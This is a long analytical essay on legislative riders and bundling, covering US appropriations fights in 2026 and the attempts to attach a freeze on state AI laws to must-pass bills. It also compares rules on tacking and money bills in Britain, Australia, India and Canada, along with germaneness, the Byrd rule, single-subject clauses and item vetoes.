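The rider also had an end date. The law firm Steptoe reports in *The Topline* (2026) that the Senate's full-year spending bills released in November didn't repeat it, although Collins and the committee's senior Democrat, Patty Murray, called keeping it a top priority. Unless a new funding law carries it forward, the budget office can issue the rule after 11 December. The Hyde Amendment has also needed renewal every year since 1976, but few of its opponents have been willing to shut down the government over it. It is not yet known whether opponents of the grant-review rider will be as reluctant.

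### The deadline of 11 December 2026

By the end of November Congress had enacted none of the 12 spending bills for the new fiscal year, so the administration and lawmakers looked to another stopgap bill to pass their other priorities. The White House asked for $5 billion for Golden Dome, a missile defence programme, and more than $21 billion for submarines. The Transportation Department wanted $50.1 billion for air traffic control. Lawmakers discussed adding the annual defence policy bill, a farm bill, disaster aid and a tax break for film production.

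The demand that could defeat the bill came from a group of Senate Democrats led by Tammy Duckworth and Tim Kaine. They proposed to bar money for offensive operations in the war with Iran unless Congress authorised them, with exceptions for self-defence and the evacuation of Americans. They had already tried to add similar language to the defence policy bill and lost on a party-line vote. This time they offered in return part of the money that the administration wanted to replace munitions used in the war.

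To some Republican senators this looks like an ordinary trade, since they want the munitions money and a few, such as Josh Hawley, want the war to end. But Cole refused to accept any limit that Trump opposed. Rosa DeLauro, the Democrat expected to lead the House Appropriations Committee from January, doubted that the threat made sense. *Dems Prepare Government Funding Plan That Restricts Iran War* (Rainey, 2026) quotes her as saying that "shutting the government down does not end the war." Her objection applies to shutdown leverage generally. A lapse in funding hurts the other side but does nothing to bring about what is demanded, so lawmakers who refuse a funding bill to stop a war may cause a shutdown while the war continues.

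By 3 December Senate negotiators said they were close to a deal. Jewish Insider's *Congressional Republicans receptive to a deal with Dems* (2026) reports that the Republican senator John Kennedy thought they were "90% there" and waiting for the White House, whose veto would upset the deal. Kennedy also claimed that Democrats had backed away from a ban on paying for the blockade of Iranian ports, and said the ban would have caused a shutdown. But the proposal Senate Democrats had united behind still contained the ban, and Hawley described the blockade as unresolved. Kennedy called the rest of the proposal "a fiction" because the administration classified all its actions against Iran as defensive. Chris Coons, a Democratic senator, also doubted that the limit would bind, since the president has constitutional powers to defend the country. If they are right, Republicans could accept a rider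 without the blockade ban because it would change so little.

The two sides also bargained over the next deadline. The White House suggested 31 March, Cole preferred to fund the rest of the fiscal year, and Murray wanted a stopgap into early 2027. Democrats had won both chambers in the midterm elections and would take control in January, so they would write the next must-pass bill if this one expired after that. Funding the rest of the fiscal year would have postponed that chance until October.

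### Why the freeze on state AI laws kept failing

A measure attached to a must-pass bill can still fail. Supporters of a federal freeze on state AI laws have tried attaching it to several bills. In 2025 the House put a ten-year ban on enforcing such laws into the Republican budget bill. The Senate was considering that bill under reconciliation, where the Byrd rule excludes provisions without a real budgetary purpose, so senators rewrote the ban as a condition that states would have to meet to receive federal broadband money.

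A compromise that would have shortened the freeze to five years collapsed, and on 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the whole provision. The margin exaggerates the opposition, because Ted Cruz, the freeze's leading advocate in the Senate, voted to remove it once it was clear that it would lose. The rest of the bill passed the same day. Its backers could drop the freeze and still pass the bill, so attaching the freeze to the bill did not protect it.

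Later that year House Republican leaders tried to add a freeze to the annual defence policy bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than six decades. Members of both parties, governors and state legislators objected, and the leaders left it out. Supporters of the freeze then proposed adding it to a package of children's online safety measures.

These failures show that a rider is protected only at the final stage, when a president or a chamber voting on a finished text must accept or reject the whole bill. Before that, somebody can usually move to strike a single provision. Senators working through dozens of amendments to a budget bill could therefore remove the AI freeze on its own, which a president without an item veto can't do. The people managing a must-pass bill are also cautious about contested additions, because each one puts at risk a bill they need. Section 157 survived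 because the managers themselves wanted it, whereas the freeze's powerful supporters were trying to add it to bills that other people managed.

The children's package isn't a must-pass bill, so refusing it would do far less harm than refusing the defence or budget bill. It would instead offer new protections to win over lawmakers who object to the freeze partly because state laws protect children. That makes it closer to a logroll, and it can succeed only if enough of them value the new protections more than the state powers they would give up.

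### What a president can do

A president can threaten to veto a bill while Congress is still writing it, when a rider is easiest to remove. Hassell and Kernell, in *Veto Rhetoric and Legislative Riders* (2016), found that riders on spending bills were less likely to become law when presidents made such threats. This fits Romer and Rosenthal's model, in which a veto shapes proposals even when nobody uses it. It's harder to say how much of the difference the threats cause, because presidents choose which riders to threaten. They may threaten riders they expect to defeat, or save their threats for riders with determined sponsors. A successful threat may also leave a milder version of the rider in the bill.

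A president who vetoes a must-pass bill has to accept what happens when it fails, so a veto works best when the president can make the other side take the blame. In November 1995 Bill Clinton vetoed a stopgap funding bill that would have raised premiums in Medicare, the health programme for older people. Two shutdowns followed, and polls showed that more of the public blamed the Republicans in Congress than blamed Clinton. The Republicans gave up most of their demands. The premium increase was a good issue for Clinton because voters could understand it and disliked it. Section 157 would have been a much worse issue for a veto, since few voters follow the rules on grant review and many Republicans supported the block.

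The president can also sign the bill and announce in a written signing statement that he will read the rider narrowly. Presidents have used these statements to declare that a provision conflicts with their constitutional powers. In 2005 Senator John McCain attached a ban on cruel treatment of detainees to a defence spending bill. The White House threatened a veto, but the Senate approved the ban by 90 to 9. George W. Bush signed the bill and stated that he would interpret the ban consistently with his authority as commander in chief.

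A signing statement can't repeal anything, and courts need not follow it. It matters when officials act on it, particularly in areas such as war and intelligence, where outsiders may not find out or may have no right to sue. The president can then keep the money and escape part of the condition, undoing the bundle after accepting it. A signing statement is much less useful against a rider like Section 157, because a published rule is easy to see and any affected university could challenge it.

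### Automatic continuing resolutions

With all these replies, refusing the bill still leads to a shutdown. Congress could prevent that by passing a permanent law, usually called an automatic continuing resolution, that supplies money whenever regular funding lapses. The Congressional Research Service lists this as one of several options.

Suppose a funding bill is worth 3 more to a president than a shutdown, but only 1 more than another year at the old rate. If Congress adds a rider that lowers the bill's value to her by 2, she signs it today, because she is still 1 better off than in a shutdown. If an automatic resolution continued last year's funding whenever no bill passed, she would refuse, because signing would leave her 1 worse off. Oregon made a similar change for its schools when it guaranteed them the previous year's spending after a failed vote, and the threat of closure lost most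 of its effect.

The protection would favour the status quo, though. Anyone content with last year's budget would lose little by blocking every new one, which would make it harder to start or end programmes. Congress might also lose some of its leverage over the executive, including its ability to win provisions like Section 157. If last year's conditions carried over along with the money, the Hyde Amendment would continue even in a year when Congress passed nothing. A president who opposed it would be protected against new riders but would no longer have a yearly chance to bargain over the old ones.

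Some proposals try to keep some pressure on the negotiators. Former senator Rob Portman's version would have cut the automatic funding by 1 per cent after 120 days and again at intervals after that, which would give lawmakers who want less spending a reason to wait. A bill by senators James Lankford and Maggie Hassan would renew the money for 14 days at a time and restrict lawmakers' travel and other business until they finished the spending bills. This seems fairer because it puts the burden of delay on the people causing it, but being stuck in Washington is a minor inconvenience for a senator who expects to win a limit on a war or a tax cut by holding out.

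## Tacking measures onto money bills in Westminster parliaments

In Westminster parliaments, the counterpart of the rider is tacking, in which the lower house attaches another measure to a bill for taxes or public spending. Tacking depends on a limit dating from the 1670s, when the English House of Commons resolved that the Lords could not alter its grants of money to the Crown. In practice the Lords could still reject a money bill, but doing so might leave the government without funds.

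The Lords could strike unwelcome clauses from an ordinary bill, but they could only accept or refuse a money bill as a whole. This put them in the same position as a US president who receives a funding bill with a rider. The limit kept taxation in the hands of the elected Commons, but it also gave the Commons power over anything it could fit into a tax bill.

### The attempt of 1704

In 1702, English law required holders of public office to take communion in the Church of England. Some Dissenters, Protestants outside the Church, took it just often enough to qualify, a practice called occasional conformity. Tories in the Commons passed a bill that year to stop this. Many in the Lords opposed it, and the House feared that the Commons would tack it to a tax bill.

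British History Online's *House of Lords Journal Volume 17* reproduces the Lords' proceedings for 9 December 1702. The Lords passed the bill with amendments the Commons disliked, then resolved that adding foreign matter to a money bill was "Unparliamentary, and tends to the Destruction of the Constitution of this Government". They made the resolution a standing order, and 63 peers signed it. It could not bind the Commons, but it probably helped commit the Lords to resisting, because peers who had publicly signed it would be embarrassed to give way. The rule survives almost word for word as Standing Order 51 in the House of Lords' *No clause to be annexed to a bill of aid or supply* (2025).

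The Commons tested that commitment two years later. After the Lords had rejected the bill in two successive sessions, the Tory member William Bromley moved to tack it to the land tax, which helped to pay for the war against France. In his speech, recorded in British History Online's *Proceedings on Mr Bromley's motion*, he argued that the need for the tax was a reason to tack, since the Lords would hardly give up the war's funding to protect Dissenters. If they did, the government could end the session, and a few days later the Commons could pass the tax again without the tack.

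These two arguments conflict, because the Lords had little reason to give in if refusal would delay the money by only a few days. Bromley's opponents thought the harm would be far greater. One minister, Sir Charles Hedges, told the house that 8,000 Prussian troops were already marching to relieve the Duke of Savoy, an ally, relying on a Commons vote to honour the queen's treaties, and that holding up the money would stop them. Sir Thomas Littleton, a former Speaker, asked what would happen if the Lords removed the tack and offered to pass the tax alone. The Lords would be breaking the rule against amendments, but he thought the nation would blame the Commons for the delay.

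The Commons refused the tack by 251 votes to 134, according to British History Online's *The first parliament of Queen Anne*. On 14 December they passed the bill separately by 179 to 131, and the Lords rejected it by 71 to 50. It became law in 1711 through a logroll, in which the Tory Earl of Nottingham joined the Whigs in opposing the government's peace plans and the Whigs in the Lords let his occasional conformity bill pass in return.

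### How "only" turned a convention into a test

For the next two centuries the ban on tacking was a convention, and its force depended on how far each house would go in a dispute over it. According to an 1860 article in The Saturday Analyst and Leader, the Lords had not always insisted on their standing order. That year they rejected a bill to repeal the paper duty. In 1861 the Commons responded by putting the repeal and the year's other tax changes into a single bill, which the Lords passed. Because the bill dealt only with taxation, it did not break the rule against foreign matter.

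The convention broke down in 1909, when the Lords rejected the whole annual budget. The budget contained new land taxes that required a valuation of the country's land, and some peers regarded the valuation as tacking because the Lords had already blocked a bill to value land in Scotland. Parliament responded with the *Parliament Act 1911*. Under section 1, if the Commons sends up a money bill at least a month before the session ends and the Lords do not pass it unamended within a month, it becomes law without their consent unless the Commons directs otherwise. The Lords can still delay most other public bills by about a year.

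The Act defines a money bill as one that, in the opinion of the Speaker of the House of Commons, "contains only provisions dealing ..." a list of subjects, including taxation, public spending, government loans and matters incidental to them. The Speaker certifies such a bill after consulting two senior members, if practicable, and no court may question the certificate.

The word "only" shifts the disadvantage of tacking from the Lords to the government. Under the resolution of 1702, the Lords had to refuse the whole bill to keep out a foreign clause. Because the Act says "only", a single foreign clause now prevents the whole bill from being certified, and the Lords keep their ordinary powers over all of it. A government that wants the fast route therefore has a reason to leave other matter out.

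The test had an immediate effect. In December 1911, the Speaker told the Commons that the year's Finance Bill, which set taxes, was not a money bill (Hansard, 1911). *Money Bills* (2024), guidance for the lawyers who draft the British government's bills, gives the later example of a 2001–02 bill that created two tax credits but did not receive a certificate because it also changed how the government administered child benefit.

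The test for a money bill allows some other matter that can count as incidental. In 1976 a Finance Bill gave tax inspectors power to demand information and search premises. Some peers called this tacking, but the Speaker certified the bill and a Lords committee rejected the complaint. A tax also qualifies even if its purpose isn't to raise revenue but, for example, to keep out foreign goods.

Spending is treated differently, since a new charge on public funds must have a mainly financial purpose to fall within a money bill. A government may therefore need the Lords' cooperation to create a benefit but not to abolish it. For example, the bills that created child trust funds and a savings scheme for people on low incomes were not money bills because their purpose was social, but the 2010 bill that ended both was a money bill because its purpose was to reduce the deficit.

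No bill has become law under section 1 without the Lords' consent. The Lords normally pass money bills in a single day without a committee stage. When the opposition asked for more time on the 2010 bill, it lost the vote.

### Australia's two rules

The framers of the Australian Constitution wanted a Senate stronger than the House of Lords, and they had seen tacking in colonial politics. In the 1860s the lower house of the colony of Victoria tacked a customs tariff to the annual spending bill, and later did the same with a grant of £20,000 to the wife of a dismissed governor. The upper house refused to pass the combined bills both times, and the colony had trouble meeting its expenses.

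Section 53 of the Australian Constitution bars the Senate from amending bills that impose taxation or fund "the ordinary annual services of the Government". The Senate may ask the House of Representatives to change such a bill, and it may refuse to pass it, which puts it in the position of the House of Lords before 1911. In 1975 the Senate held up the government's funding until the governor-general dismissed the prime minister, Gough Whitlam.

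Sections 54 and 55 therefore limit what the House can send to the Senate. Under section 54, the bill that funds the ordinary annual services must deal only with that funding. Under section 55, laws imposing taxation must deal only with the imposition of taxation, and any other provision in them is "of no effect". Apart from customs and excise laws, each such law must also deal with only one subject of taxation. This prevents the House from putting all the taxes into one bill, as the Commons did in 1861.

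Courts enforce section 55 but leave section 54 to Parliament, mainly because the two sections are worded differently. Sections 53 and 54 concern "proposed laws", meaning bills still before Parliament, and since its early years the High Court has treated them as rules for the two houses to apply to each other. Section 55 concerns "laws", and judges ordinarily decide whether an enacted law is valid. Section 55 also states the consequence of a breach, whereas section 54 does not, so a court enforcing section 54 would have to invent one.

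The penalty in section 55 can produce strange results. In 1987 Parliament added an immigration clearance fee to the Migration Act, and the airline Air Caledonie challenged it. The High Court decided in 1988 that the fee was a tax. Read literally, section 55 would then have kept the tax and voided the rest of the Act as "other matter" in a law imposing taxation. The court instead held that the amendment adding the fee was invalid.

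Governments have adapted by splitting their tax legislation. One short Act imposes the tax, and another, which the Senate may amend, sets out how to calculate and collect it. The goods and services tax of 1999 needed three imposition Acts, one each for customs, excise and everything else. The Senate has to protect itself under section 54, and has done so fairly well. In 1965 it secured an understanding that the government would put items such as new policies and public works into a separate spending bill that senators could amend.

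### India's Aadhaar Act

India's Constitution adopted the British wording but combined it with a weaker upper house. Under Article 110, a money bill contains only provisions on listed financial subjects and matters incidental to them. If anyone disputes whether a bill qualifies, the decision of the Speaker of the Lok Sabha, the elected lower house, is "final". The Rajya Sabha, the upper house, can't reject a money bill. It has 14 days to suggest changes, which the Lok Sabha may ignore. A government therefore gains more by falsely labelling a bill as a money bill than the Commons could have gained by tacking in 1704.

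Aadhaar is a 12-digit identity number linked to a person's fingerprints and iris scans. The 2016 Act that gave it a legal basis let the government require it from people claiming subsidies and let companies use it to check identities. The governing party lacked a majority in the Rajya Sabha, and the Speaker certified the bill as a money bill. The Rajya Sabha proposed five amendments, and the Lok Sabha rejected all five the same day.

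Jairam Ramesh, an opposition member of the Rajya Sabha, challenged the certificate in the Supreme Court. At a hearing in May 2016, described in Legally India's *SC hears the Aadhaar #NotAMoneyBill Challenge*, the Attorney General argued that courts could not review it. Surendranath pointed out in *Aadhaar Act as a Money Bill* that if the Attorney General was right, it didn't matter whether the Act met the conditions of Article 110.

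In September 2018, India's Supreme Court upheld most of the Aadhaar Act by four to one. The majority accepted that judges could sometimes review the Speaker's certificate that a bill is a money bill. They treated the rule on subsidies as the core of the Act, because the money comes from the Consolidated Fund, the government's main account, and treated the other provisions as incidental to it. They also struck down the provision with the weakest connection to public money, which let companies use the Aadhaar identity number.

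Justice D. Y. Chandrachud dissented and called the use of the money-bill route a "fraud on the Constitution". In his view the court could not save the Act by removing the worst clause, because the Rajya Sabha had lost its vote on every clause. This was his main disagreement with the majority. The majority's approach resembles Australia's section 55, under which the government loses only the offending clause, while Chandrachud's resembles the British rule, under which the whole bill loses its protection. His approach gives governments much more reason to label bills honestly.

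In November 2019 a five-judge bench struck down changes to India's tribunals that the government had also passed as part of a money bill. The bench doubted the 2018 Aadhaar ruling, saying that the majority had not properly considered the word "only", and referred the money-bill question to a larger bench. In January 2021 the court refused to reopen the Aadhaar ruling. Chandrachud again dissented, because the larger bench had not yet decided the question.

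The money bill question was still pending in August 2026, according to The Indian Express' *Money Bill route pending before Supreme Court* (2026). A seven-judge bench is to decide it, and the answer also affects the law against money laundering. Roy, in *Supreme Court moots dedicated afternoon slot to hear long-pending Constitution Bench matters*, reports that the court counted 29 such references that month and considered hearing them for two hours every afternoon. ETV Bharat's *7-Judge SC Bench To Hear Issue Concerning Legislative Privileges On Oct 6* (2026) describes the two seven-judge hearings the court had scheduled for the autumn. Both concerned other questions, one of which judges had referred to a larger bench in 2003.

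The government continues to use the money bill route. In August 2026 it passed a bill raising the number of Supreme Court judges from 34 to 38 as a money bill, citing recurring costs of about 106 million rupees a year. The government can argue that the bill qualifies because the Constitution charges judges' salaries to the Consolidated Fund. But Patel and Luthra, in *Money bill or constitutional shortcut*, object that the size of the country's highest court is more than a budget item. If the cost of new posts is enough to make a bill a money bill, a government could bypass the Rajya Sabha on almost any law that creates an office.

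### Canada's divided votes

Canada's appointed Senate rarely blocks a budget, so it is members of the House of Commons who must accept or reject the whole package. Canadian budget bills have often contained much besides the budget. One from 2012 ran to more than 400 pages, amended or repealed about 70 laws and rewrote the rules for environmental assessment. Budget votes are matters of confidence, so defeating such a bill would normally bring down the government or force an election.

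For a long time Speakers held that they had no power to split a bill. In 1982 the opposition tried to force a split by staying away from a vote on a large energy bill. The bells calling members to vote rang for about two weeks, until the government agreed to divide the bill into eight.

Since 2017 a standing order of the Canadian House of Commons has let the Speaker divide the vote on a government bill whose parts have no common element. The House debates the bill once but votes separately on each group of clauses at the second and third readings, the two main votes on a bill. Budget bills are exempt if they contain only measures announced in the budget, so a government can avoid a separate vote on an unrelated measure by mentioning it in the budget documents.

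Dividing the vote lets members oppose one part of a bill and support the rest, much like an item veto, but removing a part still takes a majority. In June 2025 the Speaker divided the final vote on a bill that combined freer trade between provinces with faster approval of large projects. Members could support the first and oppose the second, but both passed. Separate votes matter most when the government lacks a majority, though the government can still declare each one a matter of confidence, so that defeating any part would again risk bringing it down.

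### Who should police the boundary

A presiding officer can rule on a tacked clause while the bill is still in the house and the sponsor can remove it, whereas a court usually rules after the law is in force and people depend on it. In India, more than a billion people now have an Aadhaar number, so a judgment against the Aadhaar Act would be very disruptive. Two Supreme Court judges called such delays "a source of institutional embarrassment" in September 2026, as The Indian Express' *Why is the 2023 Election Commissioner appointment law controversial* reports.

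The argument for letting a court decide is that the Speaker owes the post to the majority, which gains from a generous ruling. British Speakers leave their party on taking office, and one ruled against the government on the 1911 Finance Bill. Indian Speakers usually remain party members. Even the British system requires considerable trust in the Speaker, who gives no reasons for a certificate and need not follow earlier decisions.

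Whether courts should review rulings on money bills should depend on what the upper house can do about a wrong ruling. The Australian Senate can refuse a spending bill that breaks section 54, so it doesn't need a court. The Rajya Sabha can't block a bill that the Speaker has certified as a money bill, so without court review, the Lok Sabha majority can decide when the Rajya Sabha has a binding vote. The court's delay is a reason to make it faster, for example by requiring it to rule before a disputed Act takes effect. That would draw judges into current political disputes, which they have good reason to dislike, but the question has gone unanswered for seven years, leaving the government free to keep using money bills to bypass the Rajya Sabha.

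## Rules on what a bill may contain

The British and Australian limits on money bills protect an upper house from one kind of package. American legislatures have rules that cover many more bills and are meant to break up packages. The US House of Representatives requires an amendment to be germane, meaning on the same subject as the bill it would change. The Senate's Byrd rule lets members strike matter unrelated to the budget from bills that use a fast-track budget procedure. Most state constitutions limit each bill to a single subject, though the federal Constitution does not.

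### Germaneness in Congress

The House adopted its first germaneness rule in 1789. The present version excludes any amendment on a "subject different from that under consideration". According to GPO's *Germaneness of Amendments*, a chapter of the official guide to House procedure, the rule is meant to protect members from proposals they could not reasonably have anticipated or prepared for. It therefore guards against surprise more than against bundling. It applies to amendments, so a committee that writes several unrelated measures into a bill before it reaches the floor doesn't break the rule.

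The majority can also waive the germaneness rule for any bill. The Rules Committee, which the majority party controls, proposes a resolution called a special rule, which sets the terms for debating a particular bill. House precedents published by GPO allow the committee to waive any rule that impedes the bill, and the House can adopt its proposal by majority vote. Leaders sometimes write the special rule so that adopting it also adds an unrelated measure to the bill. The Congressional Research Service (2025) describes an order for 2025 and 2026 that lets members contest whether the House should consider a special rule that waives germaneness, but a majority decides that question too.

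The Senate has no general germaneness rule and requires germane amendments only in particular situations, such as after 60 senators have voted to end debate, so it could put the stopgap of September 2026 into a bill about trade with Africa. When the House receives such a text, members can demand separate votes on Senate provisions that would not have been germane in the House. GPO's *Deschler-Brown Precedents* records this right, which would let the House reject one part of a finished package and keep the rest, but a special rule can waive it too.

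Both chambers also bar new law in general appropriations bills. In the House, as Budget Counsel's *Rule XXI* explains, members automatically keep the right to object once a committee has reported the bill, so that the House can strike the offending provisions. Drafters have several ways round this:

- They can write the provision as a limitation, as Henry Hyde did with abortion, though a limitation may not give officials new duties.
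- They can use a continuing resolution, which House precedents don't treat as a general appropriations bill.
- In the Senate, they can argue that their amendment is germane to some piece of new law that the House has already put in the bill, and a majority of senators decides whether it is.

In 1995 the Senate overturned a ruling against a rider on endangered species. That precedent made the Senate's ban on legislative riders unenforceable until senators restored the ban in 1999.

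### The Byrd rule

Budget reconciliation avoids the filibuster, the practice of blocking a bill by refusing to end debate. The law that created reconciliation limits Senate debate on these bills to 20 hours, so ending debate doesn't require 60 votes. Congress first passes a budget resolution that tells certain committees how much to change spending or revenue, and their proposals go into one bill. Committees soon noticed that anything else they put in the bill also escaped the filibuster. In 1985 Senator Robert Byrd counted 122 extraneous items in a single bill and persuaded the Senate to adopt a rule against them.

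The Congressional Research Service's *The Senate’s Byrd Rule* (2025) sets out six tests. A provision is extraneous if it:

- doesn't change spending or revenue, or the terms on which the government spends or collects money;
- raises spending or cuts revenue when its committee has missed its budget target;
- falls outside the jurisdiction of the committee responsible for that part of the bill;
- has budgetary effects that are "merely incidental" to its other effects;
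- adds to the deficit in years after those the bill covers, without savings in the same part of the bill to offset it;
- changes the main Social Security programmes.

The "merely incidental" test causes most of the disputes because it weighs a clause's effect on the budget against its effect on policy, and the two have no common measure. A clause that moves a lot of money can fail if it changes policy even more. In 2021 senators used the test to keep out a $15 minimum wage. The Congressional Budget Office, which estimates what legislation will cost, had found that a nearly identical bill would add $76.9 billion to deficits over ten years but would also directly affect the pay of 17 million workers.

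The wording of a provision can decide whether it breaks the rule. In 2015 the House voted to repeal the requirement in the Affordable Care Act that most people have health insurance. The parliamentarian, who advises the Senate on its rules, called the requirement a "massive, national policy change" and advised that repeal would break the rule, although repealing it together with a similar requirement on employers would have saved about $147 billion over ten years. The Senate instead kept the requirement and cut the tax penalty for ignoring it to zero. She accepted this because Congress had often used reconciliation to adjust taxes and penalties. President Obama vetoed that bill, but Congress did the same thing in its 2017 tax law.

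In a process known as the Byrd bath, staff from both parties argue over a draft before the parliamentarian, and sponsors usually drop or rewrite what she advises against. The Hill reported that in 2025 she advised against a section that would have let the executive branch reorganise or abolish agencies without congressional oversight. If the section had passed, Congress would have given up its say over every later reorganisation in a single simple-majority vote.

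If a doubtful clause reaches the floor, any senator can raise a point of order against it. If the presiding officer agrees, the clause is removed and the Senate continues with the rest of the bill. Waiving the rule or overturning the officer's ruling takes 60 votes. A challenge can target just a few words. In 2025 Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader, used one to remove the name "One Big Beautiful Bill Act" from the Republican budget bill, since a title neither spends nor raises money. The Congressional Research Service's *The Budget Reconciliation Process* counts 83 points of order up to 2022, of which 73 succeeded at least in part, while 60 of 69 attempts to waive the rule failed. These figures miss most of the rule's effect because they leave out the clauses that sponsors withdrew beforehand.

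One such withdrawal came in 2026, when Senate Republicans added $1 billion for White House security, partly for President Trump's new ballroom, to their immigration bill. The parliamentarian advised in May that this failed the jurisdiction test, and Democrats who had argued against the clause made her advice public. *Golden Ballroom Slush Fund Violates Byrd Rule, According to Senate Parliamentarian*, from Senator Jeff Merkley's office, explains that a project this large involves agencies under many committees, whereas the clause was in the Judiciary Committee's part of the bill. Republicans promised to redraft the clause but left it out of their revised text in June. The White House blamed the parliamentarian. Ferris (2026), in *Senate Republicans drop Trump ballroom funding from immigration bill*, reports that some Republican senators also worried about how the spending would look before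 the midterms, so the rule may have helped them avoid an open dispute with the president.

Money for Customs and Border Protection in the same bill survived a similar objection. According to the Senate Budget Committee's *Senate Parliamentarian Advises Byrd Rule Violations*, the sections "as drafted" paid for activities outside the Homeland Security Committee's jurisdiction. The revised text gave the agency $19.1 billion in that committee's part of the bill and $13 billion in the Judiciary Committee's, according to the entertainment site Attack of the Fanboy's summary of reporting by The Hill, *Senate GOP scraps $1 billion for White House ballroom from budget package*. Dividing the money between the committees probably answered the objection, and if so, the rule changed little except which part of the bill the money was in.

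Republican leaders also used a content rule to protect the bill from amendment. Senators from both parties wanted the bill to restrict a Justice Department fund of nearly $1.8 billion for people who said they were victims of political prosecution. Amendments to a reconciliation bill must be germane, so the leaders removed $1.46 billion of Justice Department money from the bill. Amendments about the fund were then no longer germane and needed 60 votes. Roll Call reported that an amendment by the Republican Bill Cassidy to limit who could be paid failed because it fell short of 60, with 52 votes in favor and 47 against.

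A majority could get round the rule without the 60 votes needed for a waiver. The parliamentarian only advises the presiding officer, who normally belongs to the majority. If the officer ignored her advice and let a clause stand, opponents would need 60 votes to reverse the ruling. AP's *Senate parliamentarian deals blow to $1 billion security proposal for White House* (2026) notes that senators rarely if ever ignore her advice on these bills. The majority leader, John Thune, can also replace her, as Trump demanded in June. Roll Call's *Partisan blame game falls on the Senate parliamentarian … again* (2026) reports that leaders of both parties have replaced parliamentarians before, but Thune defended her as a fair referee.

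Controlling how a bill's budgetary effects are calculated is a less conspicuous way around the rules. The Senate's presiding officer relies on the chair of the Budget Committee to determine those effects. In 2025 the chair, Lindsey Graham, measured the Republican tax bill against a baseline that assumed expiring tax cuts would continue, so making them permanent appeared to cost almost nothing. Under the usual method, the limit on later deficits had forced the drafters of the 2017 law to make many of the same cuts temporary.

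### One subject per bill

State limits on what a bill may contain usually come from the state's constitution. CSG Midwest's *Capital Closeup* (2024) counts 43 states with some form of single-subject rule. According to an article by the law firm Duane Morris, Washington's constitution also requires the title to state the subject, while Arizona's allows a bill to include "matters properly connected therewith". Courts enforce these clauses after a bill becomes law, usually when someone harmed by the law sues.

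Judges generally ask whether a law's provisions are reasonably connected to one general purpose. *The Single Subject Rule*, a law review article, finds that state courts have mostly read "subject" broadly and rejected most challenges, though they have found more violations in recent decades. It describes the case law as unpredictable "I know it when I see it" decisions.

A Nebraska case shows how generously courts can read a single-subject rule. In 2023 a bill to ban abortion after about six weeks fell one vote short of ending debate. Legislators then added a 12-week ban to a bill restricting gender-transition treatment for minors, and it passed. The state's supreme court upheld the law in 2024, reasoning that both parts concerned medical care. Justice Lindsey Miller-Lerman, in dissent, accused the majority of holding legislators to a looser standard than voters. In 2020 the court had kept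 a medical cannabis initiative off the ballot for containing more than one subject, although all of it concerned cannabis.

Gilbert (2006), in *Single Subject Rules and the Legislative Process*, argues that legal doctrine can't define a subject and that the single subject rule's traditional aim of stopping logrolls is misguided. A logroll need not be harmful, and the public can see a compromise more easily in one bill than spread over several. He considers riding a separate and more threatening practice. The parts of a logroll pass because their supporters need one another's votes, whereas a rider is attached to a bill that would have passed without it. He therefore defines "subject" politically, by a clause's place in the bargain more than by its topic. This is close to the test for extortion used earlier, with a legislative majority in place of a single veto holder.

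A judge could apply the distinction by asking whether the rest of the bill would have passed without the disputed clause, but the answer can mislead. In the earlier example of three voters and three projects, each project was worth 5 to one voter and -2 to each of the others. A bill with two of the projects gives two voters a gain of 3 each and the third a loss of 4. It would fail if either project were removed, so the judge would find no riders. A bill with all three projects is fairer because everyone gains, but it would still pass if any one project were removed, so the judge would find riders in it. Judges would also have to guess the results of votes that never took place, and sponsors would have an incentive to claim that each clause was essential.

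Courts that find a violation can sever the offending clause or void the whole act. In August 2025 a Minnesota trial judge severed a ban on binary triggers, which make a gun fire on both the pull and the release, from a 2024 act of more than 1,400 pages and left the rest in force. In 2023 North Dakota's supreme court voided an entire budget act in a dispute over who sat on the state pension board, and legislators had to return for a special session to pass its contents again as separate bills.

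Voiding a whole act deters sponsors more than severing the offending clause, but it also causes more disruption, a trade-off present in the dispute over India's Aadhaar Act. Severing also suits riders better than logrolls. If a clause was included to win someone's vote, removing it leaves one side with its half of the bargain and the other with nothing, whereas voiding the act treats both sides alike. But if judges can only void the whole act, they may prefer to find no violation.

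### How far a drafter can stretch a subject

| | House germaneness rule | Byrd rule | State single-subject clauses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may object | Any House member | Any senator | Usually anyone the law harms |
| When | When a member offers an amendment | While the Senate considers the bill | After the bill becomes law |
| What a successful objection does | Keeps the amendment out | Removes the clause and leaves the bill | Removes the clause or voids the act |
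| Whether the majority can switch it off | Yes, with a special rule | Not openly without 60 votes | No, unless the state amends its constitution |

Single-subject clauses seem to stop the most miscellaneous packages and allow most others. Critics usually complain that a drafter can always find a heading broad enough to cover everything. The Nebraska ruling supports this complaint, since "medical care" would cover a large part of any state's laws. But courts sometimes reject a heading as too broad. In 1997 the Illinois Supreme Court rejected "public safety" as the subject of an act that covered matters as different as sex offenders and fuel fees, because accepting it would have made the rule meaningless.

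Under the House germaneness rule, a bill that covers more subjects is open to more amendments, so widening a bill gives opponents more chances to change it unless a special rule blocks their amendments. Senate leaders had the same reason to narrow their immigration bill in 2026. A single-subject clause creates no comparable disadvantage for a broad bill, except that a vague title may itself violate the clause.

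The Byrd rule depends mainly on a provision's budgetary effect, which an outside office can estimate, so drafters who want to include other policies have to stretch their connection to the budget. They did this when they set the penalty for not having health insurance to zero and when they rewrote the freeze on state AI laws as a condition on broadband funding.

Even a precise definition of "subject" would not separate extortion from trade, because leverage doesn't depend on how similar two measures are. If the legislature had added an unwanted second dam to the governor's dam repair instead of a stadium, the bill would have had a single subject by any definition, but she would still have had to accept the new dam to get the repair. A strict court would strike down a bill for the stadium and the hospital, even though she would welcome that trade.

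## Item vetoes and partial vetoes

Rules on what a bill may contain let legislators or judges decide which parts belong together. An item veto gives that choice to the executive, so the governor in the earlier example could strike the stadium. The governor could also strike an unwanted second dam, which no single-subject rule would have excluded.

Brown (2012), in *The Item Veto's Sting*, counts 44 US states that allow item vetoes, 30 of them only on spending bills. His model shows how the power helps a governor when one bill covers several issues. Suppose her ideal is 0 on each of two issues, and without a bill the outcome is 0 on the first and 5 on the second, which is 5 away from her ideal. The legislature wants 4 on the first and 3 on the second. A bill with both changes also leaves her 5 away in straight-line distance, so she has no reason to veto it. With an item veto, she can strike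 the first change and keep the second, which leaves her only 3 away. The legislature wanted the second change anyway, so by the earlier test it was using that change to extort the first.

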